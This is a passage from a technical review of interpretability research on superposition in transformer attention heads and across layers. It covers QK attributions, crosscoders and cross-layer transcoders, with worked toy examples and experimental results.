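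As Adler notes, this doesn't rule out better designs for a single head. The construction by Vaintrob and colleagues may be one, since they estimate that a single head needs only about m/d_model dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. So in theory, much of the advantage of several heads could come from Adler's method of undoing the overlap.

In experiments, though, several heads worked better. Adler trained the simplified layer on 64 to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions. Performance jumped within a narrow range of D_K, and the smallest D_K that gave nearly perfect results was about 1.19 × (m log m)/d_model. The best arrangements had many heads, with a median of 11 dimensions each.

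Some of the single heads may have failed for the simpler reason that they couldn't use enough key dimensions. A head's QK matrix has a rank of at most d_model, which limits the head to d_model key dimensions. For 256 items in 32 dimensions, Adler's formula gives more than 50 key dimensions.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Adler trained a one-layer transformer on 6,144 common tokens, using GPT-2's 768-dimensional token vectors unchanged. The model had to look up a memorised partner of the current token and then find the context vector that contained it. Models with several heads and a D_K of 512 came close to perfect accuracy. Among the single-head models with a D_K of 256 or more, some failed completely and the rest stayed at about 81%. The complete failures suggest that a single head is also harder to train.

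These results concern superposition within heads. In Adler's constructions, each relation belongs to exactly one head, and many relations share each head's dimensions. Overlapping features can therefore be a reason to have many heads even when no attention feature is spread over several heads.

### Reading the pairs in a language model

With a dictionary of features for a real model, one can calculate the table T from the head's weights. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude Haiku 3.5, using SAEs trained on the residual stream. They write the vector at each of the two tokens as a sum of SAE features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the product gives terms that add up to the attention score. They call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. They also calculate how much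 each head contributes to each link between features, and this shows which heads are worth examining.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair raise the attention to "Sue". One pairs a feature for "Mary" at the current token with a feature for the token after "Mary" at the earlier "Sue". The other is a feature for names of aunts and uncles, active at both tokens. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with names of aunts and uncles, contribute little. A table with two separate pairs like these has a rank of at least 2. This is a great simplification, since several other pairs also contribute, including one between the constant bias and features for names in general.

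When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the colour in the question to "banana". In concordance heads, the pair of yellow and banana raises the attention score and the pair of red and banana lowers it. Discordance heads do the reverse. Each group then writes features for a plausible or an implausible statement. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

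They tested this by adding a feature for red to what these heads read from the colour token in the yellow question, and subtracting a feature for yellow. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguish between "18+5=23" and "18+6=23".

The heads probably do not store a separate rule for each of these cases. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to give high scores to similar vectors, so the concordance heads may perform a general test of whether two things agree. This resembles the case in which a linear map replaces a long list of pairs. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which kinds of properties the heads can compare.

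The discordance heads also show that a negative entry in T isn't necessarily interference. Luger and colleagues measured a similar effect in the head that attends from a country to a city in a different country. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After applying the head's query and key weights and subtracting the averages, the cosine is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and about zero for a country and cities in other countries. The head turns a slight similarity into a strong negative match, which makes it prefer the foreign city.

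QK attributions explain scores, but not the resulting attention pattern. A head may attend to a token because that token's score is high or because all the other scores are low. The method also gives the terms for the other tokens, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter, so someone has to inspect them by hand. Luger and colleagues also haven't found out how often real heads follow priority rules, such as attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B. Both toy models based on skip-trigrams depended on such rules, but the score of a single pair of tokens doesn't reveal these rules.

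Another limitation is that any head's scores can be expanded into pairs of features, whether or not anything is in superposition. The SAEs that supply the dictionary were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to make the table of pairs simple. Kamath and colleagues cite work that did train SAEs for this purpose, using a learnable mask over the pairs of features and a penalty that made the mask sparse.

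### Trying to learn the pairs

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn a simple set of pairs directly from a head's query and key vectors. In their method, QK diagonalization, one encoder turns the query vector at position t into activations q_i(t), and another turns the key vector at position s into activations k_i(s). Query feature i can interact only with key feature i, so the score is

Σ_i q_i(t) k_i(s)

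The softmax of these scores should match the head's original attention pattern. Training minimises the squared difference between the two patterns, with penalties that limit how many features are active. In later experiments, the features could read from all the heads in a layer, and learned weights determined how much each feature affected each head's pattern.

The results were poor. Jermyn and colleagues considered a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less a faithful match, but had trouble reaching it with far fewer active features than d_head. An attention score is already the sum of d_head products, one for each coordinate of the query and key vectors, so a dictionary that needs about d_head active features is no sparser than the original head.

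In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on the attention scores, however many features were available. These features were usually easy to interpret. Some performed induction on surnames, others on words for directions, and others on syllables in words that start with C or K. In the experiments on single heads, the remaining features were almost never active. In the experiments on whole layers, half of the remaining features raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled.

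This leaves open whether the failure comes from the method's assumptions or from poor training. Jermyn and colleagues suspected the assumptions were at fault, and that a reasonable number of pairs with one direction on each side might not be enough to reproduce how heads attend. Adding features normally reduces an autoencoder's error at a given L0, but it did not do so here. They therefore began working on features that read several dimensions from each token.

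A simple example shows why such features might be necessary. Suppose a head prefers months close to the current one, and gives month b a score of cos(30° × (a − b)) when the current month is a. This equals

cos(30° a) cos(30° b) + sin(30° a) sin(30° b)

One feature that reads two dimensions from each token can reproduce this rule exactly. Sparse pairs of single directions would split the rule up, for example into one pair for each current month. Induction on particular words suits such pairs much better, because each word needs only one pair and few pairs are active at a time. This may be why induction features were the ones that worked.

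There are also signs of poor training. Features that cancel one another increase the sparsity penalty without reducing the error, so a better optimiser should have removed them. Jermyn and colleagues found this puzzling.

The one-to-one pairing may also be a problem. In Goodfire's small model, one query subcomponent worked with different key subcomponents to attend to the previous token and to punctuation. QK diagonalization would have to learn such a query direction twice. The "Mary Sue" example fits one-to-one pairs better, but it is only one prompt.

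If the method's assumptions are wrong, some attention features would need more than one direction at each token. This would not refute superposition, because those features could still overlap. But it would remove one of the simplifications that made the neuron theory so useful, since the 2022 toy model gives each feature a single direction.

Luger and colleagues similarly still suspected in 2026 that a sum of heads with a d_head of 1 might not approximate every real head well. This claim differs from the one about QK diagonalization, which adds the pairs before the softmax, whereas separate heads each have their own softmax. Suppose a head adds 3 to a token's score for each of two conditions the token meets. One token meets both, five meet only the first and five meet only the second. Ignoring all other tokens, the head gives 67% of its attention to the token that meets both. Two separate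 heads, one for each condition, would each give that token only 16%, because the five other tokens that meet the same condition get the same score.

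## What cross-layer superposition is, and what only looks like it

The toy models and methods for attention have mostly dealt with one layer at a time. Cross-layer superposition is the hypothesis that parts of several layers jointly compute one feature, so no single layer's output fully contains it. This counts as superposition in the sense used for neurons only if the layers also compute more sparse features than they have neurons or heads.

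Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that this kind of sharing is less strange than it sounds. Suppose two successive MLP layers compute the functions f₁ and f₂. Leaving out attention, the residual stream after both layers is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If the second layer's computation doesn't depend on the first layer's output, the result after both layers is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), the same as a single layer with both sets of neurons would produce. Two layers of 3,072 neurons then act like one layer of 6,144. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra edge that lets the earlier layer influence the later one. A feature in superposition already draws on several neurons, and when two layers act like one, those neurons can be spread across both.

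### When layers can share the work

The argument fails if the later layer depends on the earlier layer's result. For example, the two heads that perform induction cannot run in parallel, because the second searches for information that the first has copied.

A layer may pick up interference from the previous layer even if it doesn't need that layer's output for its own computation. A neuron with input weights w receives an extra input of w · f₁(x), which is zero only if the first layer's output, f₁(x), is orthogonal to w. This is hard to arrange when the residual stream has more features than dimensions. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so whatever one layer writes slightly changes the scale of the next layer's input.

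The inputs must also stay in the stream until the last of the sharing layers has read them. They usually do, because layers only add to the stream, but Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one.

Lindsey and colleagues think it may be natural for layers to share the work of computing a feature when a model has more layers than a circuit has steps. In a 50-layer model, many layers could compute a one-step feature, or they could each compute part of it. The next step in the circuit can then happen only after the last part is computed. If a computation takes as many steps as the model has layers, each step has to be completed within a single layer.

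These conditions make sharing possible, but they don't explain why training would produce it. One reason could be that the number of features a group of neurons can compute grows faster than the number of neurons. Suppose n neurons can compute n^1.5 features. Four layers of n neurons can then compute 4n^1.5 features working separately, but (4n)^1.5, or 8n^1.5, working as one layer. If the number of features grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, pooling them would gain nothing. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) considers two models that should have the same capacity even though one has half as many neurons. It argues that cross-layer superposition could make up for the missing neurons only if the number of features represented across layers grew faster than linearly.

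The exponent of 1.5 comes from Hänni and colleagues, who proved that networks of width d can compute sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their networks, wider layers can also pass on more information, but pooling the neurons of several transformer layers does not widen the residual stream. Shi and colleagues found no published limit on how many features a model can spread over several layers. The existing limits apply to a vector of known width at a single place in the network.

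### Carried forward, built in steps or computed in parallel

A feature can be present in several layers without being in cross-layer superposition. One layer may compute the feature, which then stays in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and feature 3, which combines them, is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features, although there are only three.

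A feature can also grow stronger from layer to layer because each layer builds on the one before, for example when one layer clearly produces the feature and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues mention this as another explanation for features that seem to form gradually.

Removing a layer's contribution can distinguish these cases. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 after layer 6. It could have got there in three ways:

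- **Carried forward:** Layer 5 writes 1, and layer 6 writes nothing.
- **Built in steps:** Layer 5 writes 0.4, and layer 6 reads this and adds 1.5 times as much, or 0.6.
- **Computed in parallel:** Layer 5 writes 0.4 and layer 6 writes 0.6, both using the same earlier inputs.

The table shows the feature's strength in each case. In the last column, layer 6 doesn't receive layer 5's output, but that output still reaches the end.

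| | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | Layer 5 removed | Layer 6 removed | Only the link from 5 to 6 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Built in steps | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Computed in parallel | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first two columns are the same whether a feature is built in steps or computed in parallel. Each layer also writes the same amount in both cases, so recording activations on this input can't distinguish them. Removing layer 6 doesn't distinguish them either. The results differ only when we remove layer 5 or its link to layer 6.

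Deleting everything that layer 5 writes may also delete inputs that layer 6 uses, which would make a parallel computation look sequential. A better test removes only layer 5's contribution to the feature, or only the link from layer 5 to layer 6. A later layer might also write more when an earlier contribution is missing, which would hide the effect of the removal.

To establish superposition, a parallel result also needs evidence that the features outnumber the neurons that compute them. Two layers with 10,000 neurons could each write part of the same 200 features without any need for superposition.

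### Seven neurons, 21 ANDs and three layers

An online commenter has described a network that meets both conditions. It uses a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the logical AND of every pair of binary features.

One neuron can compute a single AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read two particular features shows whether both are active.

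In this small example with hand-picked subsets, there are seven features and seven neurons, and exactly two neurons read each of the 21 pairs of features. The last column assigns the neurons to three layers.

| Neuron | Features it reads | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 |
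| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 3 |

Suppose features 1 and 2 are active. Neurons F and G each read both features and output 1, while the other neurons read at most one of them and output 0. The readout for this pair averages F and G, so it is 1. Ten other pairs use either F or G and have a readout of 0.5, and the remaining ten have a readout of 0. A threshold of 0.75 therefore picks out the right pair.

The method needs sparse features. If features 1, 2 and 3 are all active, the readout for each of their three pairs is correctly 1, but the readout for the pair 1 and 5 is also 1, even though feature 5 is inactive. This happens because features 1 and 3 make neuron D output 1, and features 1 and 2 make neuron F output 1.

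With random subsets, averaging over more neurons makes such errors smaller. Let m be the number of features, d the number of neurons and s the largest number of features active at once. Hänni and colleagues show that if one feature of a pair is active, the error is at most of order s² (log m)²/√d. For a fixed s, the network needs on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons to keep all errors below ε. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the network needs fewer neurons than the simple method only when m is very large. With 100 features and every constant in the formula set to 1, keeping errors below even 1 would require about 200,000 neurons, compared with 4,950 for the simple method.

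The commenter proposed assigning each neuron to a random MLP layer. One part of the residual stream is reserved for the input features and another for the ANDs, so no layer's output can interfere with another layer's input. In the small example, this takes 7 + 21 = 28 dimensions. Each neuron adds half its output to the direction of each of its six pairs, and the final result is the same as if all seven neurons were in one layer.

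The intermediate results are different. When features 1 and 2 are active, only neuron F has written to the stream by the end of layer 1. The readout is then 0.5 for each of the six pairs among features 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the stream does not show which of these ANDs is true until neuron G writes in layer 3. The commenter expects an SAE trained on the stream before the last layer to find mostly half-computed nonsense. Removing layer 1 would leave the readout for the pair 1 and 2 at 0.5 without changing G's output, as expected for a parallel computation.

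This network shows that cross-layer superposition can exist, but nobody trained it. It also keeps inputs and outputs in separate dimensions. With 100 features, this takes 5,050 dimensions, far more than the 768 in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. In a real model, the inputs and outputs would probably overlap, and the extra edge between layers would cause errors.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the ANDs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. This makes the idea somewhat more plausible, because the neurons don't have to be coordinated with one another, and coordinating them would be harder across layers than within one. But later layers would still have to learn which combination of neurons to read for each AND. According to the commenter, the most convincing evidence from a real network would be a circuit with sparse features or operations that cannot be traced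 to any single MLP layer.

### A neuron that needs the residual stream

The second example comes from a trained model. In January 2024, Anthropic described a neuron in a one-layer language model trained to have sparse activations. The neuron responded mainly to three unrelated things: the "'s" in "it's", the "/" in "and/", and the "of" in "many of" or "some of". No other active neuron could tell these cases apart, yet the model made sensible predictions for each.

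It could do so because the residual stream also carries information about the current token directly to the output. Suppose the neuron adds 5 to the logits of "not", "or" and "the", which could follow "it's", "and/" and "many of" respectively. When the current token is "/", the rest of the stream adds 3 to the logit of "or" and subtracts 3 from the other two. If 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0, the probability of "or" is about 10% with the neuron alone, 2% with the rest of the stream alone, and 75% with both.

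Anthropic called this superposition between the neuron and the residual stream, and suggested that it might be a case of cross-layer superposition. Someone who looked only at the MLP layer could not tell the three cases apart. The example also shows that a penalty meant to make neurons sparse can push part of a representation out of the MLP layer and into the residual stream, where it is harder to study because the stream has no privileged basis.

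However, this example is weaker evidence of superposition than the AND network. The neuron's output and the token information can together represent the three cases along three independent directions, so there are at least as many dimensions as cases. The neuron is polysemantic, and its output is ambiguous without the token information elsewhere in the stream, but the example doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions. The token information is also carried forward rather than computed by another layer.

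The researchers then trained a model in which the MLP output replaced the stream instead of being added to it. This prevented the neurons from relying on the stream but severely reduced performance. The drop doesn't measure how much the model depended on this kind of sharing, because the change also removed everything else in the stream.

### Heads in different layers

Attention heads in different layers could also share a task, as the commenter on gated attention blocks suggested. In the two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams, for example, the predicting head could be in the first layer and the cancelling head in the second. Both heads need only the original tokens, so the algorithm would work as it does in one layer. If we removed the first head, the second would still lower the logit of the completion when the earlier token [0] is absent, even though there would be no increase to cancel.

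The same task could also be done in steps. A first-layer head could record whether [0] is present, and a second-layer head could use that record to determine where it attends. Either way, two heads in different layers would share a task, but only the previous arrangement could be cross-layer superposition, and only if there were a shortage of heads.

### Attempts to train an example

In the notes that described the polysemantic neuron, Anthropic listed building a toy language model with cross-layer superposition as an open problem. No one appears to have published such a model since, but researchers have trained related networks on lists of numbers.

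*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network with 100 input features and two MLP layers of 25 neurons each. It has to output x + ReLU(x) for every feature. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, and each feature has a fixed random direction in it. The trained network used neurons in both layers for each of the features examined. A simple solution would have given one neuron to each of 50 features and ignored the other 50, so no feature would have depended on both layers.

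*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) adds a network with 102 features and 51 neurons spread over three MLP layers. Both papers used these networks to test methods for splitting weights into simpler parts. The earlier method recovered parts that spanned two layers, but struggled with more than two because it was sensitive to its settings. The later method also worked with three layers.

These networks are the closest thing to a trained example, but it is doubtful that they compute in superposition. The researchers measured a neuron's contribution to a feature by multiplying how strongly it reads the feature by how strongly it affects the corresponding output. This measure leaves out any effect of the first layer on the second, so the second layer could still be correcting or amplifying what the first one wrote.

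On the same task, the apparent success of a one-layer network with 50 neurons came from its noisy residual stream. The multi-layer networks have the same kind of random stream, so they may have the same flaw.

Other researchers later trained a one-layer network that does seem to compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition with 50 neurons, using five to seven neurons for each feature. They trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which more heavily penalises ignoring half the features. But they also removed the residual connection. The argument for cross-layer superposition depends on that connection, because it gives later layers access to the original inputs. A version with several layers would have to restore the connection without bringing back the noise that made the earlier results misleading.

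## Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders as evidence

If several layers compute a feature together, a sparse autoencoder trained on one of those layers can capture only part of it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. For one token, let a_l be the activations of layer l. The crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l a_l + b_enc)

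â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

In a crosscoder, all the layers contribute to one list of feature activations, f, but each layer has its own decoder, so a feature can have a different direction in each layer. Features in two layers count as the same feature if they are active on the same tokens.

The training loss is

Σ_l ‖a_l − â_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

where d_i,l is the decoder direction of feature i in layer l. The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder directions. It might seem more natural to join the directions into one long vector and use its length, √(Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖²), but the sum makes the loss comparable to that of ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and a decoder length of 1 in each of four layers. The penalty is then 4, whether one crosscoder or four SAEs represent it. With the length of the joined vector, the crosscoder's penalty would be only 2.

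The sum also makes it easier to find features that belong to particular layers. If a feature has a length of 1 in one layer, giving it a length of 0.1 in another adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the length of the joined vector. Training with the joined vector could therefore spread features across many layers. However, the joined version needs fewer active features for the same error, and cross-layer transcoders, a later method, use it.

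### One dictionary for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It was also much sparser when they counted features active anywhere in the model. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

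The researchers attribute the gains to redundancy between layers, which lets the crosscoder merge many copies of a feature into one. This redundancy is expected in a residual stream, because a feature that one layer writes can stay there for many layers. Merging the copies makes the crosscoder sparser even if only one layer computed the feature.

The length of a feature's decoder vector in each layer shows how strongly the feature is present there. Most features in a random sample were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many faded gradually or remained strong in most layers. When the researchers limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. They found no typical width beyond which adding layers stopped helping.

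The directions of most features were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the features were strong. The researchers concluded that the residual stream does not simply carry these features along unchanged. They also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on that layer's output. Many features appeared in both places, often in quite different directions, which suggests that the MLP layer reads these features and writes them again in a new direction. Several layers can therefore write the same feature even if one of them has already finished computing it.

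A crosscoder can also reconstruct activations well without explaining how the neurons produce them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports a test of this in a 33-million-parameter language model. For every token and every neuron in an MLP layer, the researchers kept only the crosscoder feature that contributed most to the neuron's input. This retained 10% of the full reconstruction's performance. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on all the other contributions, and one of these retained 63%. The penalty could raise the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Two crosscoders can therefore have about the same reconstruction error but imply quite different accounts of what the neurons do.

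### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related method to trace computations through a model. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x_l be the stream that the MLP in layer l reads, and y_l its output. Then

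f_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec,k→l f_k

JumpReLU outputs zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. A per-layer transcoder has the same encoder but predicts only its own layer's output.

Cross-layer transcoders gave simpler graphs of how a model reaches its answer than per-layer transcoders did. For an analogy between capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had a length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37%, and the rest came from reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with the cross-layer transcoder in place of its MLPs. They tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's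 in 50% of cases.

Cross-layer transcoder features are better candidates for cross-layer superposition than the features of a crosscoder trained on the residual stream. The transcoder predicts each MLP's output, so a feature that one layer writes and later layers do not change needs only one decoder direction. If a feature has strong decoders in several layers, several MLPs write to the residual stream when it is active.

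However, we cannot tell from the decoders whether these MLPs work in parallel. Suppose layer 5 contributes 0.4 to a feature and layer 6 contributes 0.6. A transcoder feature that reads the stream before layer 5 can reproduce both outputs with decoders of 0.4 and 0.6. The same decoders work equally well if layer 6 computes its 0.6 from layer 5's output, because that output also depends on the stream before layer 5.

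Ameisen and colleagues give an example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activate one another in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and a feature missing from the dictionary can no longer break the chain. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the researchers write, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

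They also suggest that one linear map from each layer to the next, shared by all features, might provide most of the benefit of separate decoders. Testing this would be informative. If one map per layer were enough, much of the benefit would come from the general way MLPs repeat what is already in the residual stream, rather than from particular features that several layers compute together.

### Two attention layers at once

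Jermyn and colleagues, whose multitoken transcoders cover only one layer, ran a separate test for attention. They used value vectors, the information each head extracts from a token before attention moves it. In an 18-layer model, they trained one SAE on the joined value vectors of all heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and one on both sets together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers contained the clearest induction heads.

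The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend over several layers. A cross-layer version of attention output SAEs gave further, weaker evidence, because it was more accurate than the ordinary version at a given sparsity and somewhat simplified their graphs.

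Information repeated across layers would produce the same saving, even if the layers shared no computation. Suppose the same 20 features are active in the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. Two separate SAEs need 40 active features between them, but a joint SAE needs only 20. More generally, if the layers share a fraction s of their active features, the joint SAE needs 1 − s/2 times as many as the two separate SAEs combined.

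Some repetition is likely. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, by Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, reports that a considerable number of features pass from one layer to the next. Layers 4 and 10 are further apart, but a value vector is a linear readout of the residual stream, apart from rescaling, so heads in both layers can read any feature that remains in the stream between them. They may use it for different purposes, since a value vector contains what a head reads but not where the information goes.

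The exact size of the saving depends on how one combines the errors of the separate SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues added the two normalised errors and divided by √2. If these errors are shares of variance and both layers vary equally, one should divide by 2 instead. Two SAEs that each leave 25% of the variance unexplained would then have a combined error of 25%, whereas dividing by √2 gives 35% and makes the joint SAE look better than it is.

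A stricter comparison would take only what layers 4 to 9 added to the residual stream and pass it through layer 10's value weights. If joint training still halved the number of active features, that would rule out features carried forward unchanged from before layer 4 as the reason, but not earlier features that layers 4 to 9 had amplified or rewritten.

### Features written to eight layers but read from two

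Decoder lengths show which layers a crosscoder writes a feature to, but not which layers determine whether the feature is active. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared these two sets of layers in crosscoders for GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered eight successive layers from the middle of the model.

For writing, they defined the norm coherence of feature i as

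Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖ / max_l ‖d_i,l‖

which is 1 if the feature is present in only one layer and 8 if it is equally strong in all eight. For reading, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and recorded the average relative change in the feature's activation, S_i,l. Functional coherence is

Σ_l S_i,l / max_l S_i,l

Suppose a feature has the same decoder length in all eight layers, but removing one layer's input lowers its activation by 80%, while removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%. The feature's norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is only (0.8 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 1.9.

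The trained crosscoders looked much like this example. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. Looking only at the decoders would suggest that nearly every feature spanned all eight layers.

These decoder lengths are much more even than those in the 2024 experiments, where most features peaked in one layer. The difference in training may explain this. Demou and colleagues kept an average of 64 active features per token and did not penalize decoder length, so training did not discourage writing to many layers. The eight layers they used were also close together, whereas the 2024 crosscoder covered the whole model.

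To get features that read from more layers, Demou and colleagues made two changes. They built each weight from three small matrices. The encoder weight for coordinate j, feature i and layer l is

E_j,i,l = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For GPT-2 Small, the matrices measure 5 by 244, 244 by 25 and 25 by 5. A feature uses the same B_i in every layer, so its eight directions can no longer vary independently. The decoder has the same form, with its own matrices. The other change, masking, hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% at each token while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is then missing on about a third of tokens, which raises the error for features that read from only that layer.

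Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence to about 4. They also cut reconstruction error by a quarter to a half compared with standard crosscoders. When the researchers had a language model sort the features, it found 3 to 13 times as many that represented a meaning rather than a surface pattern such as digits or closing brackets. Demou and colleagues caution that the language model's classifications are not always reliable and that they trained each version only once.

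The table shows how well the best single feature could classify texts, for example by language or subject. Each score is an F1 score averaged over six tasks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared matrices | Shared matrices and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
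| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The shared matrices alone gave the best scores in every model, but functional coherence stayed at about 2. Adding masking raised coherence and lowered the scores. The improvement in these features as classifiers therefore did not come from reading from more layers.

Low functional coherence is also weak evidence against cross-layer features. If a feature is present in all eight layers of the residual stream, a crosscoder can read it from the layer where it stands out most and still write it correctly to the other seven. Even a feature that several layers compute jointly is complete in the stream after the last of them writes its part, so it can also be read from a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads every feature from one layer by design.

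High functional coherence is no better evidence for cross-layer superposition, because masking favours features that remain recognisable when a layer is missing. A feature that one layer computes and the residual stream carries forward remains recognisable because every later layer contains a copy. The low scores mainly show that decoder norms are a poor guide to which layers a feature depends on.

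### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation with several steps look like one step. One group of researchers demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. The network determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first MLP layer computes

p₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), p₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

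p₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), p₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and its second computes

q = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then p₁ and p₃ are 1, so q is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and q is 0. The second layer cannot compute q without the first layer's results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but all eight features it used were in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which q is 1. The feature for the input above, for example, wrote to p₁ and p₃ in the first layer and directly to q in the second. The other four detected inputs in which one of the pairs did not differ.

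Taken literally, this transcoder describes two layers working in parallel from the original inputs. But cutting the link between the layers breaks the network. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and their second-layer features read p₁ to p₄, as they should.

The training loss explains why the cross-layer version skipped a step. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, an active feature adds a penalty of

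λ tanh(c ‖d_i‖ f_i)

where d_i joins the decoder directions for all layers into one vector and c is a constant. Take λ, c and the activation to be 1, and let each output that a feature writes have a size of 1. A first-layer feature that writes to p₁ and p₃ has a penalty of tanh(√2), or 0.89. If it also writes to q, the penalty rises only to tanh(√3), or 0.94. Using a separate second-layer feature for q would add tanh(1), or 0.76. The shortcut is much cheaper, and it costs nothing in reconstruction error.

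The researchers suggested adding up the lengths of the decoder directions instead, as a crosscoder does. A commenter who had tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were distributed over layers. This may be because the tanh levels off, so further decoders add little to the penalty for a feature that is already strongly active. In the example, with the sum inside the tanh, the shortcut has a penalty of tanh(√2 + 1), or 0.98, while two separate features still have a combined penalty of 1.65.

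Other commenters questioned how much the toy model proves. One wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder's output differs from the network's, such as values other than 1 and −1, since a wrong account of a circuit matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers liked the idea, but replied that two different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school do. Another commenter pointed out that a single layer could solve the whole task and asked whether the skipped step mattered. The researchers answered that they had built the network to use two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how a model solves a task.

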